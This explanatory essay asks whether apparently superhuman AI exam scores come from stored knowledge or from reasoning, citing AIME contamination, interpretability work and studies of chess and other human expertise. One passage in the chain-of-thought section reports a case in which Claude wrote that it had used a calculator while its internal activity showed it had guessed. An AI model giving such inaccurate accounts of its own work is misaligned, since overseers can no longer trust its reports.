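# Knowledge breadth and reasoning skill in apparently superhuman AI performance

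## What counts as knowledge and what counts as reasoning

Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, and the strongest now outscore human experts on many academic and professional tests. They may do so because they have stored far more knowledge than any person could, because they reason better than people do, or both. Psychologists have studied a similar question about human experts for decades. The answer for language models affects what we should expect them to be able to do next. Stored knowledge should help mostly on tasks that somebody has already solved in writing, while reasoning skill should help on other tasks too. People who forecast dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable large-scale harm, therefore need to distinguish between the two.

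A single exam question shows why that is hard. In February 2025, American high-school students sat the AIME, a three-hour mathematics exam with 15 questions, no calculators and no partial credit. The first problem, according to Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, was to find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, "17" means b + 7 and "97" means 9b + 7. LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME I Solutions* gives a short derivation. If b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it must also divide 9(b + 7) − (9b + 7), which is 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 is greater than 16, and the only divisors of 56 above 16 are 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

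A solver could also have reached 70 by remembering a similar problem. Someone had asked on Quora, a question-and-answer site, in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7 evenly. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests language models on new mathematics contests as soon as they come out, found that page, along with similar versions of 8 of the year's 30 AIME problems online. A solver who remembered such a page would get the same mark as one who did the algebra.

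The models may still have reasoned their way to the answers. Balunovic and colleagues judged that the overlapping problems were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. The scores they reported also show that a model can gain little from having similar problems online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got about 12% of the 30 problems right, although about 27% of them had a close match online. But when a particular model answered 70, that answer alone does not show whether it relied on memory or reasoning.

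### Facts, procedures and derivation

Factual knowledge is stored information about what is true, for instance that the answer to a particular problem is 70. Procedural knowledge is stored information about how to do something, such as a proof technique or a routine for finding bugs in a program. Reasoning is combining or transforming available information, in one or more steps, to derive something not already stored.

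A small change to the exam question separates these. If 97 is replaced with 95, b + 7 must divide 58 instead of 56, so b is either 22 or 51 and the answer is 73. A solver who had stored only the number 70 gets this wrong. A solver who had stored the trick of subtracting a multiple of the divisor to eliminate the unknown gets it right with a little arithmetic, and so does a solver who had never met the trick but found it on the spot. The last two hand in identical work, although the one who found the trick did far more of the deriving.

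Most tasks require both knowledge and reasoning. Even the solver who invents the trick relies on stored facts about number bases and multiplication, and the one who remembers the trick must still notice that it applies. Mathematicians recognise this in people. In *AIME 2025 and data contamination*, a thread on a forum for users of the Lean proof checker, Rute (2025) asked whether anyone can write a completely new contest problem. Joseph Myers replied that much of problem solving is spotting similarities to ideas seen before and working out how to combine them. He added that a contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad who already knows a solution can write it out for full marks. This is not considered cheating, though it shows little about the contestant's ability to invent solutions.

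Where reasoning begins is partly a matter of definition. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define it narrowly. They reserve "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of earlier text, and between that and reasoning they place "comprehension", which covers learned associations that survive rewording. One of their examples of recall is a multiple-choice question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", a label that a reader who has never met it cannot work out by thinking. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the previous steps found. Applying the subtraction trick by rote to new numbers hardly counts as reasoning on that definition, though it just qualifies on the broader one because nobody had stored the number 73. Some researchers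 would instead treat a model's reasoning as itself a stock of stored procedures.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychology has an older pair of terms for a similar distinction. In 1943 Raymond Cattell divided adult mental capacity into "fluid" and "crystallized" ability. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints his definitions. Fluid ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field", which fluid ability first built but which no longer need fresh insight. Crystallized ability therefore includes practised skills, such as the subtraction trick once learned, as well as facts. Brown argues from the two men's letters that Cattell took the core of the idea from Donald Hebb, who had spoken of intelligence A and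 B.

The evidence for the distinction comes largely from differences between people. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the pattern. Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, report that models with several factors fit such data better than a single factor of general intelligence, and that fluid scores fall from early adulthood while crystallized scores hold steady or rise. Critics reply that fluid ability is nearly indistinguishable from the general factor, and that crystallized ability adds little to explaining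 why people's scores differ.

Both sides of that dispute are talking about variation in a population. Cattell and colleagues made this explicit in a formula for a person's performance P on an intelligence test:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

Here G is innate endowment, dG is the development that environment adds to it, c is how close the person's upbringing was to the culture of the test, and t is familiarity with tests. The terms f and fv are temporary fluctuations in ability and in will, e is chance error, and K covers special abilities. Apart from K, the terms stand for ways individuals vary. An ability that everyone had equally would not affect the correlations, however much the tests depended on it.

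The terms also need care when applied to machines because a language model did not grow up as a child does, and its abilities may not develop together as a person's do. Hebb worked with patients after brain surgery. One man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on tests without language. Hebb concluded that a general level of intelligence is a useful idea for growing children, whose abilities mature together, but useless for a patient whose abilities are no longer at similar levels.

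A test that measures reasoning in people may not measure it in language models. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models and counted GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, as a test of fluid reasoning. It may well be one for a child who has not seen such problems, but Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has already seen 10,000 of them can solve the next by something more like muscle memory. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across the models but left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

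### How a model stores what it knows

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight. Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards, has about 7.3 billion weights. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over a vast amount of text stores information in the weights, though no single weight holds a fact the way a line in an encyclopedia does. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights without looking anything up.

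*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes what researchers have found inside these networks. Training produces "features", patterns of internal activity that each represent one thing across many descriptions of it. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. Links between features correspond to facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Models also store some passages word for word. Sometimes, late in training, a network that seemed only to have memorized its examples abruptly begins to solve new ones, a change researchers call grokking. Its internal complexity usually drops at the same time. The network has replaced a long list of cases with a compact rule, so its weights now hold something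 closer to a procedure than to a set of facts.

The way models store facts makes it hard to say whether a model knows one. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", which *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) takes as a sign that the weights store facts in one direction. A model can also fail to recall a fact that is in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes this from the case where a model works out a fact it never stored from other facts, and gives a question about the band Oasis as an example. Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s, and it hosted early gigs by new bands. A model can combine these facts to give the right answer without having stored it.

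Recall and derivation can occur together in one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". They traced which features influenced which and found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step was real. They also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this example shows that such mixtures exist, but not how common they are.

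### What a chain of thought adds

The Dallas example took place within one forward pass, a single trip of the input through the model's layers. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can follow one another before the next word comes out. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer, loosens this limit. The model writes down a partial result, reads it back as input and continues from there, for as many steps as the problem needs. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an idealized model of the usual design can carry out any computation if it is allowed to write as many steps as the computation takes.

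Turning off a model's chain of thought does not isolate its knowledge from its reasoning, because the chain of thought also helps it recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models whose chain of thought can be turned on or off. Turning it on improved performance even on mostly simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The rest seems to come from related facts that the model writes down before answering. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the list to the same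 model with its chain of thought off. This recovered most of the gain, as measured by whether any of up to 100 attempts was right.

The text a model writes does not reliably show how it arrived at its answer. Anthropic has asked whether Claude's written steps are sometimes a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news report on the company's research, describes a case in which the model wrote that it had used a calculator when its internal activity showed that it had guessed incorrectly.

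### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or very similar ones, in a model's training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two forms. If the data included the test questions themselves, the test may measure only memorization. If it included many other problems of the same type, the model may have learned the type, in which case a test meant to measure reasoning measures familiarity instead. The Quora page falls between the two because it states the same problem in different words.

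Balunovic and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, using human contestants' scores to check whether one exam was easier. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than the human scores would predict, often by 10% to 20%, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40%. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest. This is fairly strong evidence that the older AIME questions were in the training data.

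Removing contaminated questions does not show how a model answers the rest. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solve grade-school problems with no chain of thought, which could mean hidden computation or a memorized solution. The paper proposes editing the questions to check for memorization. A model that is recalling an answer should keep giving it when the question's meaning changes, and may fail when only the wording changes. This check detects memorized answers but not memorized solution methods. Balunovic and colleagues make the same objection to altered problems in general, because they require the same pattern of reasoning as the originals.

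### Three meanings of "superhuman"

In the *MathArena* tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. Calling that result superhuman could mean any of three things.

Apparently superhuman performance could mean that the model knows more facts and techniques in more fields. This knowledge would be valuable even if the model had no skill at deriving results. Myers remarked in the Lean thread that a system with no original ideas could still be a useful research tool if it had the whole mathematical literature in memory and could point to an obscure old paper.

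A model's higher exam score could mean that it reasons better than people with the same knowledge. The score does not establish this, because nobody made sure that the model and the people knew the same things. A fair comparison would have to match the techniques each side had already practised as well as the facts they knew, and a technique is much harder to supply with the question than a fact.

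Superhuman reasoning could also mean that the model learns new things from less experience than a person needs, which is close to how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence. An exam score doesn't measure this unless we also know how much practice went into it. Suppose a student can solve a new kind of problem after 3 examples and a model needs 10,000. The student is a far better learner, even though both may get the same score.

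## How stored knowledge makes people experts

Much of the early research on human expertise used chess. Reaching a professional level takes years, the rules are easy to model on a computer, and Elo ratings put all competitors on one numerical scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 76% chance of winning. Strong players might win because they calculate further ahead than weak ones, which is reasoning, or because they recognise patterns they have met before, which is knowledge.

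### How chess masters choose a move

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, published the founding study in 1946. He asked players to find the best move in a position and recorded them thinking aloud. Grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs, and chose them sooner, but they did not examine noticeably more possibilities or look much further ahead. They seldom considered more than 100 continuations. Chase and Simon (1973) summarised the result in *Perception in Chess*, saying that masters are very good at coming up with the right moves to consider, while weaker players spend a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones.

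In *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels. Their average results were as follows.

| Level (Elo rating) | Positions considered | Average depth, in half-moves | Different first moves considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 58 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 58 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 57 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
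| Class B (1600–1800) | 34 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Masters considered about half as many first moves as class A players and looked slightly deeper on average. Differences in the number of positions searched were small enough to be due to chance. The longest line anyone calculated, 23 half-moves, came from a class A player who perhaps could not judge the positions along the way and so did not know when to stop. Ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and 18% after Gobet controlled for how much and how deeply each player had searched. So something besides search helped the stronger players, probably recognition, though the study did not measure it directly.

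Later work partly supports de Groot. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated the study with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, but the results otherwise fitted de Groot's conclusion. Campitelli and Gobet, however, used very complex positions in *Adaptive expert decision making* and concluded that earlier research had vastly underestimated how much experts can search. Their players sometimes searched ten times as much as players in earlier studies, with a clear advantage for the stronger ones. Experts seem to rely on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and to calculate at length when they need to.

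Search can also improve with practice. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, had 30 people play five sessions of a four-in-a-row game on a small board. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead that person planned. Players gained about 90 Elo points over the five sessions. Using the model, the researchers estimated that 36 of these points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer features of the board, and they found no gain from judging the features better. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version, though these users did get better at judging features. All these players were new to the game, so the study is weaker evidence about people with ten years of practice.

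### The recall experiments

In his best-known experiment, De Groot showed chess players a position from an unfamiliar master game for a few seconds and then asked them to rebuild it from memory on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that a grandmaster put 93% of the pieces in the right place, while the weakest player, who was about class A, managed barely 50%.

Chase and Simon repeated this with a master, a class A player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at positions with 24 to 26 pieces. On average the master then placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about 8 and the beginner about 4. Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces from real positions over the board at random. On these boards the master did no better than the others, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore had a better memory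 only for boards that looked like real chess positions.

The master did not need to remember a whole game to recall a position from it. In a follow-up with nine positions from published master games, the master recognised four, always within a second, but recalled the other five nearly as well (79%, compared with 83%).

Chase and Simon proposed that the master was remembering groups of pieces. Short-term memory holds only a few items at a time, but an item can be a chunk, a familiar pattern the expert has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. If a master has room for about five chunks and remembers 20 pieces, each chunk must contain about four pieces. To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they copied a position that stayed in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they had taken in with one glance, and they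 usually took longer when they had to look again. Chase and Simon therefore counted a pause of two seconds or more in the memory test as the start of a new chunk. The master's chunks were larger than those of the weaker players, and many were common pawn formations.

The theory also explains how masters find good moves with so little search. A chunk can be linked in memory to moves that tend to work in that pattern, so recognising the pattern brings a few promising moves to mind. This makes chunks a form of procedural knowledge, as described in the previous section. The master may once have had to work out why a move was good, but now only needs to recognise the situation.

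### A small advantage on random positions

Stronger chess players remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, although psychology textbooks long reported that they had no such advantage. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group had done better than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. Most of the individual differences were too small to be statistically significant with so few players, but if skill made no difference, the strongest group would do better in at least 12 of the 13 experiments less than 0.2% of the time. For every 400 additional Elo points, players recalled about one more piece from random positions, compared with about five more from real ones.

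Chunk theory can explain this. Small familiar patterns sometimes turn up by accident when pieces are scattered, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them. An expert who relied only on an overall understanding of the position would have no such help. Sala and Gobet (2016) found similar results for music, programming and other games in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*. Across 28 samples with 903 people, the correlation between expertise and recall of scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished. Scrambling therefore removes most, but not all, of the advantage experts get from stored knowledge. Later tests that gave language models random chess positions may also have left some of that advantage in place.

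### Templates and the size of a master's store

Some results did not fit the original theory that masters hold chunks in short-term memory. If they did, doing another task should push the chunks out. Yet when one experimenter made players wait 30 seconds and do something else before rebuilding the position, their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. Masters could also remember four or five boards shown one after another, which have far more pieces than short-term memory should be able to hold, even in chunks.

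Gobet and Simon proposed template theory in response to these results. A template is a large chunk that develops from a type of position the player has met many times. It has a fixed core and slots that the player can quickly fill with the details of a particular board. Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?* describes one that their program CHREST learned from master games. The template's core specifies the squares of 13 pieces. In one position, CHREST filled the slots with five more, including the white king and a white rook, so a single template supplied 18 pieces. CHREST takes a quarter of a second to fill a slot and eight seconds to learn a new chunk.

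To test the theory, Gobet and Simon showed real and random positions to 20 players for between 1 and 60 seconds. They described the percentage of pieces each group recalled, P, with the equation

P = 100 − B e^(−c(t − 1))

where t is the viewing time in seconds. The quantity 100 − B is the percentage recalled after one second, and c is how quickly the player takes in the rest. On real positions masters started at about 71% and class A players at about 25%, and c was 0.435 for masters and 0.033 for class A players. On random positions the starting values were only 19% and 9%. The program reproduced most of this pattern. When the researchers turned off its template slots, its recall after ten seconds fell from 84% to 64.5%, well below the human masters, who scored between about 85% and more than 96%.

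Estimates of how many patterns a chess master knows vary widely. An early simulation suggested between 10,000 and 100,000, and writers often quote 50,000, which is close to the number of words a competent speaker of English knows. Gobet and Simon needed about 500 chunks to simulate class A players, 10,000 for experts and 300,000 for masters. These numbers depend on the program they used, and they acknowledged having no strong independent evidence of how many chunks masters actually store.

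Serious chess players memorise openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game, and this knowledge is easier to count. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) analysed 76,562 games from 2008 and recorded when a player first left the known sequences. Stronger players followed them for longer. Chassy and Gobet combined this result with assumptions about how many good moves each position offers, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

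None of this proves that stored patterns cause good play, since years of practice could improve a player's memory and moves separately. Comparing players with themselves gives better evidence. Chassy and Gobet describe an experiment in which players dealt with positions from openings they specialised in and from openings they did not play. The players did better on their own openings by one standard deviation of chess skill, or 200 Elo points, about the difference between a grandmaster and a master. Each player's general ability was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the player had learned about those openings.

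This kind of expertise is deep but narrow. Researchers estimated that a player needs at least ten years to learn enough patterns to become a master. If other fields are similar, nobody has time to become an expert in more than a few. A language model trained on text from every field does not have that limit, so it could know about far more fields than any person, even if it knew less than a specialist in each one.

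### Physicists and doctors

Physics experts and beginners can notice different things in the same problem. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates tended to group problems with similar objects, such as ramps or springs. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle that would solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects were different.

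An expert who sees a ramp problem as an energy problem has solved much of it before writing an equation. Seeing it that way depends on having learned which principles apply to which situations, though it may look like better reasoning.

The result is less clear-cut than many summaries suggest, and the difference between experts and beginners is one of degree. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures*, note that attempts to repeat it often fail because the outcome depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, also got different results from the original when they tested students in three introductory classes. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* reports that similar-looking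 problems misled experts too, and that beginners who thought in terms of principles sorted problems much as experts did.

In *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) observed doctors examining actors who played patients. Some of the doctors were considered outstanding diagnosticians by their colleagues. Nearly all the doctors thought of a few possible diagnoses within minutes and then gathered information to test them. Those considered outstanding did not follow a noticeably better method, and success on one case was a poor guide to success on another. If good diagnosis came mainly from general reasoning skill, a doctor who did well on one case should usually have done well on the next.

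The usual explanation for this inconsistency is that a doctor's success depends on what they know about the particular disease. Luck could also contribute, because each doctor saw only a few cases, and it would make doctors look inconsistent even if some were better reasoners overall. The study therefore supports the claim that doctors share a common method more strongly than the claim that general skill hardly matters.

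### Separating knowledge from general ability

People who know a lot about a subject may also be more able in general. To separate knowledge from general ability, researchers looked for hobbies and sports that people of all abilities follow closely.

*Text Processing of Domain-Related Information for Individuals with High and Low Domain Knowledge* (Spilich, Vesonder and colleagues, 1979) compared students who knew a lot about baseball with students who knew little. Both groups listened to a description of half an inning of an invented game. Those who knew baseball remembered more of it, especially the events that affected the score, while the others were more likely to remember incidental details. The two groups had similar scores on a reading test, so reading skill could not explain the difference. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether knowledge would make up for a lack of ability.

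Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, compared the effects of knowledge and aptitude in several hundred German schoolchildren. They divided the children into four groups by how much they knew about football and how they scored on general aptitude tests. All the children heard a story about a football match that left some things unsaid and contained contradictions. Low-aptitude children who knew a lot about football remembered the story better than high-aptitude children who knew little, and were better at drawing inferences and noticing contradictions. Among the children who knew a lot about football, aptitude made little difference.

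The inferences matter because drawing them is a form of reasoning. A child who knows the rules can work out from a few words that a goal will not count, but even a bright child who does not know them lacks the premises to do so. The study does not show that general ability is unimportant for harder tasks, because a story about a sport may be easy enough for every child who knows the sport to follow.

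Ceci and Liker (1986), in *A Day at the Races*, studied 30 men who regularly went to horse races. The researchers classed 14 of them as experts because they could predict which horse would start as the favourite in at least nine out of ten races. They then gave all 30 men 50 invented comparisons between horses and used statistics to work out how each man combined information such as past speeds and the quality of the opposition. The experts' judgements depended on complicated interactions between these factors. Yet experts and non-experts both had an average IQ of about 100, and IQ was almost unrelated to how complex a man's judgements were. Some experts with low IQs used more complex methods than non-experts with high IQs.

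In *Is It Smart to Play the Horses?*, Detterman and Spry (1988) criticised the study's methods and statistical conclusions, and Ceci and Liker published a reply. The small sample is a serious problem because, with 14 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between IQ and skill among the experts. Its measure of expertise is also unusual, because the odds depend on how other people bet, and a man could predict them well without being good at picking winners. The study shows that people with ordinary or low IQ scores can learn to make very complex judgements in a field they know well, but it cannot show that IQ is irrelevant to how well they make them.

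### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Stored patterns can lead someone who recognises a problem to apply the solution that worked before and miss a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed this in two papers from 2008. They asked strong players to find the shortest win in a position where a well-known sequence forced checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one did it in three. Many found the familiar sequence and then failed to find the shorter one. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter one, which showed that the original problem was within the first group's ability.

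*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* tracked the players' eyes. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. *Inflexibility of Experts* estimated that the effect reduced players to the level of people about three standard deviations, or some 600 Elo points, weaker. The strongest players were less affected, and grandmasters usually found the best solution. Gobet mentions a similar result from another chess researcher, Pertti Saariluoma, who found that masters usually chose a familiar route to checkmate over a shorter one.

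These experiments separate knowledge from reasoning more clearly than an ordinary test score can, because a careful search finds a better answer than the remembered method does.

### From general problem solvers to expert systems

Artificial intelligence researchers had a similar debate. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who later studied chess players, wrote the General Problem Solver, a program whose method was supposed to work in any field. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If it could not take that action yet, it set a smaller goal of making the action possible. This worked on logic exercises and puzzles, where a few rules describe everything that matters, but it did not work well on practical problems, which have too many possible actions for a program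 that knows little about the subject.

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, took a different approach. He had written EPAM, the memory program on which Gobet and Simon later based CHREST. From 1965, Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements using rules that chemists supplied. Programs of this kind became known as expert systems. Another Stanford program, MYCIN, used several hundred if-then rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists reviewed recommendations for ten patients with meningitis without knowing which came from the program. They judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

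MYCIN used a simple method of reasoning that chained rules together and kept a rough score of how certain each conclusion was. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum argued that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject, and only secondarily from how general or powerful its method of inference is. He later called this the knowledge principle. MYCIN is good evidence for the principle within one narrow field, but it also shows the limits of relying on knowledge alone. The program outscored specialists on meningitis but could not handle a broken leg, because it had no rules for injuries of that kind.

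IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied on search far more than any human player does. It examined around 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, while de Groot's grandmasters rarely looked at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. Deep Blue also had a library of openings and rules for judging positions that experts had helped to tune. Researchers therefore cannot infer from the human studies how much of a machine's expert-level score comes from knowledge, and have to measure that in the machine itself.

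## What general reasoning ability adds to human expertise

The football and chess studies show that knowledge can make up for a good deal of general ability. They show less clearly whether ability still helps people who already know their field well. Psychologists have investigated this by giving skilled people tests of general reasoning and checking whether the higher scorers also perform better in their field. One such test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out which item comes next in a pattern of shapes.

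### Reasoning tests and chess skill

In *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. They calculated how strongly chess skill correlated with four general abilities, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In a 2018 correction, they fixed a mistake in how they had adjusted sample sizes when a study reported several results for the same people.

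| General ability | Correlation with chess skill (2016) | After the 2018 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.24 | still statistically significant |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | still statistically significant |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | no longer significant |
| Crystallized ability | 0.22 | no longer significant |
| Average of the four | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Crystallized ability here means vocabulary, comprehension and general information. It excludes knowledge of chess, which matters far more. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so an average correlation of 0.22 corresponds to about 5%. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) cites a study in which a chess-specific measure correlated 0.68 with players' ratings, which corresponds to 46%.

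After the correction, fluid reasoning correlated more strongly with skill among weaker players, at 0.33 for players without a tournament ranking and 0.10 for ranked players. This fits the psychologist Anders Ericsson's argument that people gradually come to rely on skills acquired through practice instead of general ability. But age or the type of measure could explain the difference. Nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked ones were children, and the studies measured skill with tournament ratings for ranked players and mostly with chess tests for unranked ones.

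A study of 263 players of the board game Go suggests that the link between reasoning ability and skill depends on how skill is measured. Hambrick and colleagues report that fluid reasoning correlated 0.27 on average with how well players chose moves in set positions, but had no significant relation to their rank. They suggest that the set positions were new to the players, whereas in a real game a skilled player can steer towards familiar ones. If so, reasoning ability helps most where players lack relevant knowledge.

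The correlation among ranked players could also be low because the players in each study were too similar. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 148 points, while the rating system assumes 200. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be in a more varied group:

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the spread in the full group divided by the spread in the narrow group. With r = 0.10 and u = 200/148, or about 1.35, R is only 0.13. The narrow range of ratings therefore explains little of the gap between 0.10 and 0.33.

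Even among beginners, knowledge of chess may matter more than general ability. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development*, a news report from May 2026, describes a study of 51 novices at a university. Their memory for real chess positions explained 35% of the differences in their ratings. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, did not significantly predict ratings once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

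### Ability as a way of gaining knowledge

General ability can affect performance directly, by helping people do a task, and indirectly, by helping them learn what the task requires. If two chess players know the same amount, but one learned it in half the time because of greater general ability, comparing how well they play now would miss that advantage. The psychologist John Hunter and his colleagues used path analysis to estimate the direct and indirect effects separately.

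*Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) analysed four studies of 1,474 soldiers in total, who repaired or crewed armoured vehicles, managed supplies or cooked. The data included the soldiers' scores on a general ability test, a job knowledge test and a work sample, in which they carried out tasks from the job.

A simplified version of the calculation uses two equations, with every score converted to standard deviations from the average:

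K = aA + error

P = cA + bK + error

A is ability, K is job knowledge and P is performance. The direct effect of ability is c, the improvement in performance that goes with one more unit of ability among people who know equally much. The indirect effect is a × b, because a unit of ability brings a units of knowledge and each of those brings b units of performance. All three numbers follow from the correlations between the measures:

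a = r(A,K)

b = [r(K,P) − r(A,P) × r(A,K)] / [1 − r(A,K)²]

c = [r(A,P) − r(K,P) × r(A,K)] / [1 − r(A,K)²]

Hambrick and colleagues report that the soldiers' ability correlated 0.46 with job knowledge and about 0.40 with the work samples. Suppose that knowledge correlated 0.70 with the work samples. Then b is (0.70 − 0.40 × 0.46) / (1 − 0.46²), or about 0.65, and c is about 0.10. The indirect effect is 0.46 × 0.65, or about 0.30. Adding the direct effect, c, gives the full correlation of 0.40, so three quarters of it runs through knowledge.

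The split between direct and indirect effects depends heavily on the assumed correlation between knowledge and the work samples. If it were only 0.50, the direct effect would be 0.22 and the indirect effect 0.18. Schmidt and colleagues found a pattern closer to the first case. Ability affected performance largely by helping soldiers learn the job, and job knowledge had the strongest direct effect on performance. *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reports a similar result for 200 students who took tests of ability and job knowledge before running a simulated truck-dispatching office. Knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and accounted for the effect of ability.

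Path analysis cannot prove that the causes run in the assumed direction. Soldiers who are good at a job may get more varied work and learn more from it, in which case the analysis overstates the effect of knowledge on performance. It helps to measure knowledge earlier, as Ree, Carretta and Teachout did in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, which included what trainees knew before training in its model of how they learned and later performed. People who are good at written tests also tend to score higher on written tests of job knowledge, so some of what looks like knowledge may be ability.

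Researchers also disagree about how large the total effect is. *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between ability and performance in entry-level jobs, higher than for any other predictor. Estimates like this rely on statistical corrections for unreliable measures and for the narrow range of people who get hired. According to HumRRO, a research organisation that studies personnel selection, Paul Sackett has since challenged those corrections and found that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests do.

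### Three ways to combine knowledge and ability

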